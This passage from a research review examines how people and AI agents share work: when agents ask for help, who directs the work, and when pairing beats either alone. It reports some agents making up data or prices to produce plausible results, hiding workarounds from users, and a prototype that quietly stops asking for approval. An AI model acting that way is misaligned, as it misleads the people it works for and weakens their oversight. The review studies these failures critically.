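The agent treats the user as another member of its team and uses a written description of them to decide when to ask for help. According to the description, the user can help if the agent is stuck, but only after it has done its best without them. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this wording by trying out the system, because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt someone. The wording sets a threshold for asking, as Horvitz's numbers do, but in words.

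They also measured the benefits of such help with a simulated user on 162 difficult questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also commented on its plans and, on 18% of the questions, supplied the final answer when the agent had none. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from these other kinds of help.

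Real people also have to work out what the agent has done before they can take over. Most of the participants who discussed this found it easy to return to a task, but two struggled. Four wanted to correct an earlier step and have the agent continue from there, but the system only let them take over at the current step.

An agent could also adjust how often it involves the user. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, an Amazon article from March 2026, describes a prototype that monitors the task's complexity, its risk and how comfortable the user seems. The prototype adds explanations and approval requests when trust appears low, then quietly removes them when trust recovers. Some early testers found the frequent messages exhausting, while others liked the guidance.

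However, a user's comfort is a questionable reason for an agent to ask less. In He's experiment, people who were more inclined to trust automation, or had more experience with automated assistants, were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had done its job correctly. Several of Amazon's testers didn't notice the adjustments until someone pointed them out. The article presents this as a sign that the system was well calibrated, but a user who doesn't notice that an agent has stopped asking may believe it is still waiting for permission, as Yue did when her instruction disappeared.

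## Who should direct the work, the person or the agent?

A rule for when an agent should ask doesn't settle who is in charge the rest of the time. Some researchers want the person to command the system as a tool, while others want the two to work as partners. A newer proposal puts the agent in charge and has it call on the person when it needs them.

### The system as an instrument

In supervisory control, an operator gives a machine its goals and limits, lets it work and takes over when necessary. Sheridan and Verplank's underwater arms worked this way. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for treating AI systems similarly, as "supertools" or "tele-bots" under human control. He objects to calling them teammates, partly because computers are "never liable or accountable".

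Responsibility alone doesn't rule out a team, since managers also answer for the work of human colleagues. Shneiderman's stronger argument is that designers who imitate human teamwork can neglect what computers do better than people. The makers of one rescue robot had it describe its camera images in text messages, although the operator could have learned more, and faster, from a photo.

Shneiderman isn't asking for less automation. In one of his examples, NASA's Mars rovers detect and avoid obstacles automatically, while dozens of operators control their systems from Earth. But hardly anyone has that many people to supervise an agent. In another, the da Vinci surgical robot, the surgeon guides the instruments from a console. By contrast, someone who tells an agent to "sort out the venue" leaves most of the decisions to it, whatever they call the agent.

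### The agent as a partner

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people coordinate. Partners agree, often tacitly, to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice if they drop out. They also make sure they know the same things. During an Army exercise, for example, an important event appeared on a shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called that person to check.

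The best reason to build agents for this kind of coordination is that handing over work creates new work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014) gives the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog helps the person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where it leads. Similarly, an agent's user no longer does the task but has to know what the agent is doing and how to redirect it. The paper names three requirements for this, and current agents can fail all three.

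**Observability** means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge about the task and its surroundings. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the system is close to its limit. An agent similarly hides a problem when it works around a missing file without reporting it. Johnson et al. warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Most people missed the agent's made-up aquarium price even though it was in the trace.

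**Predictability** means acting in ways that others can reasonably rely on when they plan their own actions. Yue relied on weeks of good behaviour in a small inbox, which was weak evidence of what would happen in a large one. Klein and colleagues point out that making agents more adaptable can make them less predictable. Amazon's prototype has this problem because it quietly stopped asking for approval when its user seemed comfortable.

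**Directability** means being able to direct others and be directed by them. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says users should be able to redirect a machine fluently as soon as they see a need. Yue could message her agent as often as she liked, but her messages didn't change what it did.

Shneiderman also wants machines that people can predict and control, so the two camps agree more than their vocabulary suggests. He even quotes Klein and colleagues' description of their ten challenges as "cautionary tales". They doubted that any automation "today or on the horizon" could fully join a human agreement to work together, and imagined that agents might one day take part as a young child or a novice does. The partner view differs in that its requirements apply in both directions, so the agent should also notice when the person is in trouble, warn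 them, and discuss the goal when circumstances change.

For this reason, the partner view also conflicts with the scales of autonomy. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites critics, including Woods and Bradshaw, who object that such scales assign each function to either the person or the machine and treat the two as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the scales show the various ways of sharing control over a function. They seem right when it comes to describing a design, but a designer can't tell from a level number what the person and the machine need to know about each other.

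Even current systems designed around AI "colleagues" tend to leave the person in charge. In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2026), Quan, Albassam and colleagues had 20 people brainstorm with several AI personas that also talked to each other. After each AI reply, the system paused until the person chose to respond, let the discussion continue or call in an AI facilitator. Participants rated their results as better and more novel than those from a single chatbot. But the personas only talked, so the study can't show whether people could redirect agents that were changing files.

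### The agent in charge

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, propose the opposite arrangement, in which the agent calls on the person much as it calls on a search engine or a calculator. The agent has a profile of what the person can do, what they know and which decisions they want to keep. It breaks the job into subtasks, assigns each one to itself or to the person, and asks the person for things like preferences, creative judgement and permission.

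Their main reason is that people are poor at managing complicated work. Breaking up a task, tracking progress and checking every constraint take attention and memory, and people have less of both than a computer does. If the AI is also better at the task itself, a person who insists on coordinating may hold it back.

To test this, the researchers recruited 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. One of the trips was a three-day visit to Santa Maria from Las Vegas for four people on a budget of $3,700. Each person did one 15-minute task with the agent in charge and a similar one with an ordinary chatbot, in varied order. The chatbot had the same travel or writing tools but left the person to organise the work. Both versions used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

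| | Person in charge | Agent in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Quality of stories, scored by a language model | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons won by stories, judged by 20 people | 37% | 61% |
| Mental effort when writing stories | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also seemed to fall in travel planning, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. One participant said the agent "did the dirty work".

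The results are good for such a small study, but they don't show that putting the agent in charge caused the improvement. Tang and colleagues say the two versions differed only in whether the system could call on the person. But the version that could do so also had a personal profile, a step-by-step breakdown of the task, and instructions on how to talk to people, including encouragement and emoji. Participants gave much of the credit to the step-by-step guidance, which an agent could provide while the person still decided what to do next.

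The agent also never worked alone, so nobody knows how much the people contributed. In travel planning, a script scored the plans on constraints such as the budget and valid flight numbers, which an agent can check without a person. The researchers had also supplied some of the travellers' preferences, such as American and Mediterranean food. A plan could therefore score well even if the participant wouldn't want to take the trip.

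### Does an agent know when the person should act?

An agent in charge has to recognise when the person is better placed to do the next step. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small maze. The agent and a person each had a figure in it, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the agent could move its own figure, recommend a direction for the person to move, or let the person choose freely. Only the agent could see the whole maze.

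Three of the four models could solve such mazes almost perfectly alone. When the person's figure started closer to the target, these three gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. When the person had no such advantage, the models almost always took the first move themselves. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone and didn't make this distinction.

So a capable agent can call on a person selectively, at least when it can see the person's advantage in its own data. In the maze it always could, because it knew both positions and everything the people knew. At work, a person is often useful because they know something the agent can't see, such as a client's mood in yesterday's meeting. Four of the paper's authors were the human players, although the results mostly concern the models' choices.

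Whenever a model let its partner make the first move, it also recommended a direction. That was sensible here, since the model had the map. But if an agent always attaches a recommendation when it asks for a person's judgement, the person may just repeat the agent's opinion.

### Who is the author?

Tang and colleagues think people still author work that an agent runs. When the agent prompts someone to choose a story's direction, that choice shapes everything that follows, and the agent carries it out consistently. The researchers also judge the system by users' opinions, including whether the result still feels like their own work. One writer said in an interview that the system had kept the intended storyline while improving its structure. But some participants felt "carried along", and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints to give people more control.

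A larger experiment measured this sense of ownership directly. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. In one group, each person wrote up to ten words and GPT-4.1 turned them into a full idea, which the person could edit. In another, the model generated analogies from other fields and then questions while the person developed the idea. Other groups got suggestions, an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

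Experts from the car industry rated both the ideas the model rewrote and those people developed by answering questions as better than the ideas of people without AI. Rewriting seemed to improve quality more (by 0.55 standard deviations, against 0.36 for the questions), but people who answered questions felt more ownership, by 0.57 standard deviations, and their ideas were more varied. In a sample of the conversations, 90% of the people whose ideas the model rewrote simply accepted its version.

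Maier and colleagues call the questioning version "human-led", but the software decided when to offer analogies, when to ask questions and when to move on. Tang and colleagues would probably call much the same arrangement agent-led. This supports their claim about authorship, because it suggests that people who supply the substance can feel like authors without managing the process. An agent that writes the whole story and asks for approval at the end wouldn't let people supply the substance.

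### Delegation in both directions

Research on how people use information systems has mostly treated the system as a passive tool. Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, argue that this view no longer fits systems that can start actions themselves and take on rights and responsibilities for a result. "Responsibilities" here means duties within a task, not the legal liability that Shneiderman says computers can't have.

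They propose studying delegation instead, both to the system and from it. A person might ask an agent to organise a conference trip, and the agent might hand back the choice between two hotels. The framework covers each side's abilities, preferences and role, then how the two assess each other, divide the work and coordinate it. It is useful for describing designs like Human Tool, where the person and the agent delegate to each other within a minute, but not for deciding which direction of delegation is better.

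Economists have a more precise theory of delegation, called principal-agent theory, in which a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort is hard to observe. A shop owner can't see how hard a salesperson works, so the owner either pays for monitoring or offers a commission on sales. The theory explains why supervising an AI agent takes effort and why a good-looking result is weak evidence of good work.

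Commission is harder to apply to an AI agent, which has no wage to lose and can fail even when its goals don't conflict with its user's. The standard theory also tends to assume that the principal knows what they want, but users of agents often don't at the start. Incentives apply better to the company that sells the agent. For example, a vendor that charges for usage has less reason than its customers to stop an agent that keeps repeating steps without making progress.

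### Who notices a wrong goal?

Work can go wrong because it drifts from a good goal or because the goal was wrong to begin with. Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, tested the first problem in experiments with 737 people. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in code. In each of 15 rounds, a selector kept the better of the last two versions, and an instructor said in ordinary language what to change. OpenAI's GPT-5 always wrote the code, while the selector and instructor were either people or GPT-5.

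After the first round, independent raters found the pictures directed by people and those directed by GPT-5 about equally close to the original. By the last round, the pictures directed by people were clearly closer, because they had improved while GPT-5's had got worse. People wrote about 18 words per instruction, mostly about what to fix, while GPT-5 wrote 755, with detailed descriptions of fur and lighting. Limiting its instructions to 30 words didn't help. GPT-5's own ratings of the pictures showed almost no difference between the two groups.

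Results were best when people gave the instructions and GPT-5 chose between versions. They were worse when GPT-5 directed some of the rounds than when people directed them all, and they declined as GPT-5's share grew. This is the strongest evidence here for keeping a person in command, but it comes from one model, now superseded, and a task in which people could quickly see what was wrong. An agent fixing a program has tests to guide it, and its user may find it much harder to notice the agent moving away from what they asked for.

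The experiment didn't test what happens when the person's goal is wrong, because the researchers supplied the picture. Suppose a manager asks for a hotel near the office, forgetting that her meeting has moved across town. An agent used as an instrument would leave her to notice the mistake herself. A partner of the kind Klein and colleagues describe would state its goal early, "a hotel within walking distance of the office for Tuesday's meeting", which gives her a chance to object. An agent in charge might ask which of two nearby hotels she prefers, and she could answer without realizing that both are on the wrong side of town.

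### Who carries the mental load?

The evidence on effort is mixed. Story writers in the Human Tool experiment reported less effort when the agent was in charge than when they used an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who answered the model's questions reported more effort than people who used an ordinary chatbot, and much more than people whose ideas the model rewrote.

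The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A story outline or an itinerary has many parts to keep track of, and an agent can take over that work. A single idea for reusing a car's camera needs hardly any coordination, so the questions only gave people more to think about. The extra effort was arguably worthwhile, since it came with better ideas than people had without AI and a stronger sense of ownership.

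Klein and colleagues warn that the signalling, monitoring and keeping each other informed that partners must do can easily take too much effort, and they list limiting that effort as one of their ten challenges. If an agent reported everything a good colleague might mention, its user would soon spend much of the day approving and acknowledging reports.

### Who can stop the work?

Unlike a surgical instrument that stops when the surgeon stops guiding it, an agent keeps working when its user looks away, so it needs a separate way to stop. Klein and colleagues recommend "policies", which are rules that limit a system's behaviour without changing its code or needing its cooperation. If the system performs badly, people could tighten these rules while it runs.

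The Human Tool design is weaker on this point. Its profile records which decisions the person wants to keep, and its instructions require the agent to get final confirmation before carrying out a solution. Both are only text in the model's prompt, as Yue's instruction was. This did no harm in the experiment, where the agent produced only plans and stories. But if an agent had a credit card, the payment system itself would need to refuse a purchase until the person confirmed it. The person would also need a stop button that doesn't depend on the model reading a message. With these safeguards, the agent could still break the job into parts, keep track of it and decide when to ask the person.

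## Which tasks go better with a person and an agent together?

Sharing control of a job only makes sense if the person and the agent together do it better than either would alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls this complementarity. Many studies check only whether people do better with AI than without it, which is a much easier test to pass.

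### A small example

Suppose an accountant and an agent each mark the same 100 invoices "pay" or "query". The accountant gets 80 right and the agent gets 85. Both are right on 70, only the accountant is right on 10, only the agent is right on 15, and both are wrong on 5.

If the accountant always knew whom to trust when they disagreed, the pair would get 95 right. If she tossed a coin for each of the 25 disagreements, they would get 82.5 right on average, which is better than she does alone but worse than the agent. To beat the agent, she has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25. If the two always made the same mistakes, working together wouldn't help.

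One experiment used the same design for two tasks, classifying pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was 73% accurate on both. On birds, people were 81% accurate by themselves and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. On hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate by themselves and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

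### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and her co-authors combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They expressed the results in standard deviations so that they could compare different measures, such as accuracy and quality ratings. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their conclusion that such systems "often perform worse than humans alone or AI alone" is easy to misread as meaning that the AI didn't help people.

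The results also depended on the task. When people had to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19, but the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no real gain. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creating content.

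In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about work delegated to agents.

In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a successor that covers only generative AI. They had AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the analysis as new studies appear, and they checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one, but the pattern is the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers.

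Better AI models alone don't seem to have produced complementarity. But the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, which often test models that are out of date by the time the studies are published.

### Does it matter who is better at the task?

The strongest pattern in the 2024 analysis was tied to whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

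A strong agent is hard to improve on, as the invoice example shows. Suppose a new agent gets 95 invoices right and the accountant still gets 80. Both are right on 77, only the accountant is right on 3, and only the agent is right on 18. To improve on the agent, she now has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 21 disagreements (about 86%), whereas 60% was enough with the earlier agent. A result that favoured working together in 2024 can therefore reverse when the agent improves, even if the person works as before.

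But the newer analysis casts doubt on the other half of the pattern, that people who are better than the AI gain from its help. It found that people gained a lot from AI when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when they were. When the person is stronger, a pair that outperforms the person also outperforms the AI, so these experiments don't repeat the clear gain from 2024.

### An agent in place of a colleague

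In the largest experiment with an AI that could act for itself, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent. The results here come from the October 2026 version of their paper, *Collaborating with AI Agents*.

Each team had 40 minutes to create as many good advertisements as it could. The partners chatted while editing the same headline, text and image. The agent, built on GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an ad. Participants weren't told what kind of partner they had until afterwards, but 94.5% of those with an agent worked it out.

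The teams made 11,024 ads, and people with an agent made 50% more ads each than people with a human partner. But two people together still made more ads than one person with an agent, so this doesn't mean that an agent is worth more than a colleague. The human pairs had to agree on each submission, which probably slowed them down.

Independent raters scored the ad text from human-AI teams about 0.32 points higher on a 7-point scale, and the images about 0.14 points lower. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on ads from either kind of team. The human-AI ads were also more alike in wording, which could be a drawback for a company that wants to test many different ideas.

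Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute these differences to the partner. But neither the people nor the agent worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether they do better together than either would alone. Someone with no partner to consult might have made just as many ads.

### Two possible reasons for the difference

The first of two changes Ju and Aral describe was in how people communicated. People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than human pairs did, and a larger share of these were about the task, such as a request for a picture of someone at a desk. Human pairs used more of their messages for things like apologising for a coffee break.

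People working with an agent also delegated more. Compared with people in human pairs, they made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, left about 58% of the text work to their partner instead of 50%, and spent more of their effort telling their partner what to do.

The partner caused both changes, since the researchers assigned partners at random. But they didn't assign how people communicated or how much they delegated, so the link between these habits and better ads is only a correlation. Human-AI teams with a larger share of messages about the task made better text and images, while those with more social messages did worse. People who were already good at using AI may have written more businesslike messages. The researchers write in the abstract that task-oriented communication "produced" these benefits, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that the analysis is correlational.

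Neither writing about the task nor delegating explains much of the 50% increase in output. Judging by the paper's coefficients, among people working with an agent, someone who wrote only about the task would have made about half an ad more than someone who never wrote about it. People who delegated more made fewer ads, though with better text. Their wording was also more uniform, so delegation may help explain why the ads were so alike.

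### Did better text bring in more clicks?

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where users saw them almost five million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people looked at the linked page.

Each extra point in an ad's text rating went with a click rate about 3.5% higher and about 5.5% more viewing time. Human-AI teams wrote better text, which the researchers estimate raised their click rate by about 1%. This effect is small and indirect, and the estimate assumes that the text itself caused the extra clicks. The link to viewing time was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted each view separately instead of averaging by ad.

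The evidence that better images lowered the cost per click is even weaker. Each extra point of image quality was associated with a cost 18 cents lower, against an average of $7.53. This association fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it weakened when the analysis included the type of team.

An advertiser could reasonably conclude that an agent can replace one member of a two-person team without measurably hurting each ad's performance. But GPT-4o was poor at judging images, and a newer agent might not have that weakness.

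### When an agent should consult someone

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent does better work when it can consult a person. They built a shared workspace where a person and an agent could both edit the work and send messages at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data, and writing the part of a research paper that discusses earlier work.

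In total, 99 people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Afterwards, they compared the result with what a fully autonomous agent had made from their original request:

| Task | Preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the process (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 3.78 |
| Analysing data | 74% | 4.06 |
| Writing about earlier research | 66% | 3.06 |

Trip planning clearly benefits from consulting the traveller, because the original request rarely includes everything they want. In data analysis, the agent did most of the coding and people asked new questions about the results. Users found the writing task more frustrating. They often knew the field and had firm ideas about how to organise the papers, so they had to give the agent step-by-step instructions.

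The comparison somewhat favours the joint result, because people were judging work they had helped to shape and the autonomous agent had only the first request to work from. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study shows that a person can improve an agent's work, but not that the pair would do better than the person alone.

Consulting someone can also keep an agent from finishing its task. This was clearer when the researchers replaced the people with a language model, because agents that consulted this simulated user often reached the 30-step limit. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 99% of the trip plans on its own but only 68% when it could also send messages. Adding a step in which it first decided whether to act, write or wait raised this to 94%.

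This version also produced better plans than the autonomous agent, scoring 0.68 out of 1 compared with 0.58. However, the scores cover only finished plans, so they leave out the cases where the collaboration failed.

For data analysis, letting the agent talk to a simulated user didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 when it could consult the user, and rose to 0.43 only with the extra decision step.

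The real sessions had problems too. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of them, such as an agent that worked without telling the user what it was doing or gave a poor summary afterwards. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by ignoring the user's suggestion and running into the same error again. Real users still made sure that every task got finished, and this persistence may have been part of the benefit of having a person there.

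The agents in these sessions ran on GPT-4o. Current agents may communicate much better, which would strengthen the case for working together, but they may also need less help, which would weaken it.

### Comparing the person, the agent and both

The most useful experiments test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Two recent ones found that the combination was best.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people play a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. Ordering too little loses sales and ordering too much costs money to store. A standard formula recommended an order, and in some versions a language model used that recommendation to make its own. Each person played three products, one in each of three arrangements:

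| Who decided the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model, with no person | 0.482 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, with the language model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |

People with the model's advice scored about 10% higher than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. They often changed the suggested order when they noticed something the model had missed. For example, the formula still counted lost deliveries as on their way. The model sometimes used that count uncorrected, while people realised that the stock was gone and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer.

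A higher average could come from weaker people copying the AI and stronger ones ignoring it, without anyone doing better than both their own judgement and the AI's. Baek and colleagues tested this by comparing how scores were distributed. Suppose 80% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 20% do when working with the AI. Then at least 60% must have gained from the combination. By this reasoning, at least 30% to 60% of people gained, depending on the product. But the average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three products, so other people may have lost by working with the AI.

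The setup in the last row of the table is the closest to delegating work to an agent. The person could give the agent general guidance but didn't approve its orders, and this did no better than leaving the person out. In this game, people seem to have been more useful when they could correct a particular order. But this was a classroom exercise with three products, and reviewing every order would take far longer in a business that sells thousands.

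*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reported an even larger advantage in coding. Agents alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with agents passed 31.11%. All 45 participants had experience coding both with and without AI.

But the researchers chose the tasks to produce this pattern. They added vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to make the tasks hard for agents, and tedious or unfamiliar parts to make them slow for people. They then kept a type of task only if a standard model solved no more than 5% of the examples and leading models no more than 10%. The result shows that complementarity is possible in coding, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs in ordinary programming. Newer agents may solve many of these tasks alone, which could remove the advantage.

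The result was the opposite for medical images. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians looking at chest X-rays or possible melanomas. The clinicians and the AI had each estimated the probability of disease and were scored on how close their estimates were to the truth. In all six settings, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. In two of the six, the clinicians' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

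In these studies, clinicians' changes to the AI's probability estimates made them less accurate on average. That doesn't mean hospitals should remove the clinician. The studies tested only this one judgement, while a clinician also has to talk to the patient, decide on treatment and answer for the result. An average score can also hide a rare, very serious mistake that a person would have caught.

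An organisation that always has people and agents work together can't see what either would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing a random sample of tasks with only the person or only the agent, and comparing each set of results with the team's. Their method redoes more tasks where the result is hard to predict, the comparison is close and repeating the work takes few resources. In simulations where one comparison was much closer than the other, it confirmed that the team had a real advantage over both alternatives in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard sampling method. The standard method did better when both comparisons were equally close.

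### Which features of a task predict a benefit?

The best-supported reason to involve a person is that they know something the agent doesn't. This can be a preference, as in trip planning, or a fact about the situation, like the lost deliveries in the inventory game. Two quite different experiments with real people support this, although neither tested the effect of this knowledge separately from everything else a person contributes. If the person can write down the missing information at the start, the agent may not need them later.

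In office work, the relevant facts are often spread across many files and people's memories. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts did such tasks with whatever help they wanted from agents, and clearly outperformed agents working alone at every level of difficulty. But the study had no group of experts working without agents, so the experts' own skill might explain the whole difference.

A benefit also seems more likely when the person and the agent can do different parts of the task. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. This doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the chance of a false positive. Only three experiments in their earlier analysis assigned the parts in advance,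 and the average gain in those could easily have been due to chance.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason to expect that dividing work between people and agents would help. The researchers compared 48 professionals with four agents on 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data and designing a logo. The agents were at least 88% faster and 90% cheaper, but their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result. They also wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual design. The researchers suggest giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the rest to people. That division would have made sense for those agents, but it needs to be revised whenever agents improve.

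Quick and reliable checking should also matter, because the pair gains nothing from a better answer it fails to recognise. Among Wang's professionals who used AI tools themselves, those who used AI for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who had it do the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. They chose how to use the tools, so the difference may partly reflect who they were or which tasks they had. But the finding fits with the coding experiment in which people missed most of the silent defects, and with the experiment in which they could see at once how a picture of an animal had gone wrong.

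The evidence that people and AI create content better together is uncertain, because the 2024 gain was not statistically significant and most later experiments did not test the AI working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI developed product ideas as good as those of two-person teams without it. The AI mainly improved the pool of ideas, while human judgement remained useful for choosing among them. This is a plausible way to divide creative work, but the experiment compared people with and without AI, so it can't show what the AI would have achieved alone.

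Adding people to a task is the least certain way to improve it. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 data-analysis sessions in Collaborative Gym, with language models playing the people. Without coordination, extra collaborators could make the results worse. Giving the team a shared memory and requiring a particular participant to approve certain actions helped, most clearly in teams of three. Without such rules, real colleagues might coordinate better than the models did, or each might assume that someone else had checked the agent's work.

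## Which people work well with agents?

People often improve an agent's work by supplying knowledge the agent lacks, so we might expect people who know more to work better with agents. The evidence partly supports this, but an expert may get good results with an agent without doing much better than they would alone.

### Knowing the subject

The largest study of this question is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model rated the user's expertise in each transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

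The rating measures a person's expertise in a particular task, so a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust, a programming language, counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if he can say exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong.

The model also judged whether users achieved their goals. A "verified success" also required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passed tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

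| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80% to 81% |
| Failure after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5% to 7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. Experts did stand out in how much the agent did per prompt, about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices. But after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the model and other differences, each step up the expertise scale went with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. Much of the original gap therefore probably reflects what experts use the agent for.

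Anthropic also compared success rates between sessions matched on things like the type and estimated value of the work. But the study is observational, and people with more expertise may differ in ways Anthropic couldn't adjust for.

The bigger problem is that a model rates both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run the right tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they count as evidence of success. A session that goes badly may also make its user look less competent. Some of the link between expertise and success therefore comes from how they were measured, and it's hard to say how much.

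### Subject knowledge or programming skill?

Anthropic concludes that subject knowledge matters more than coding ability. To test this, it had a model infer people's occupations from clues in their files, such as legal filings or clinical data. The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were almost identical, at 89% and 88%. Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success. They may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell the agent it did what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

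This is encouraging for people outside software, but a job title is a poor measure of programming skill. Many scientists have written code for years, and a lawyer who chooses to use a coding agent is probably more technical than most lawyers. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the comparison between occupations doesn't appear to adjust for this. A script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts is usually easier to get right than a change to a bank's payment system.

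Anthropic also can't see what happened to the code afterwards. In the experiment with silent defects, people with more Python skill fixed more of them, so someone who knows accounting but not Python may miss a fault that a programmer would notice.

### Experts who worked more slowly with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that AI could slow experts down. In the trial, 16 programmers worked on large, mature software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

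The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a reported bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Allowing programmers to use AI increased the time they took across 246 tasks by 19%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%.

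The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they often spent time checking and changing code before rejecting it. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay because of older data.

The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. One said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, using a tool called Git hooks for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. The study had too few tasks to compare familiar and unfamiliar ones reliably, but the pattern is plausible.

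METR's finding also fits with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic measured whether people succeeded with an agent, while METR measured how much AI sped them up or slowed them down. Suppose an expert can fix a bug alone in 60 minutes but takes 70 with an agent, because she has to clean up its code. A newcomer to the project takes five hours alone and three with the agent. The expert is more likely to end up with a good fix, but only the newcomer saves time.

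### What the follow-up changed

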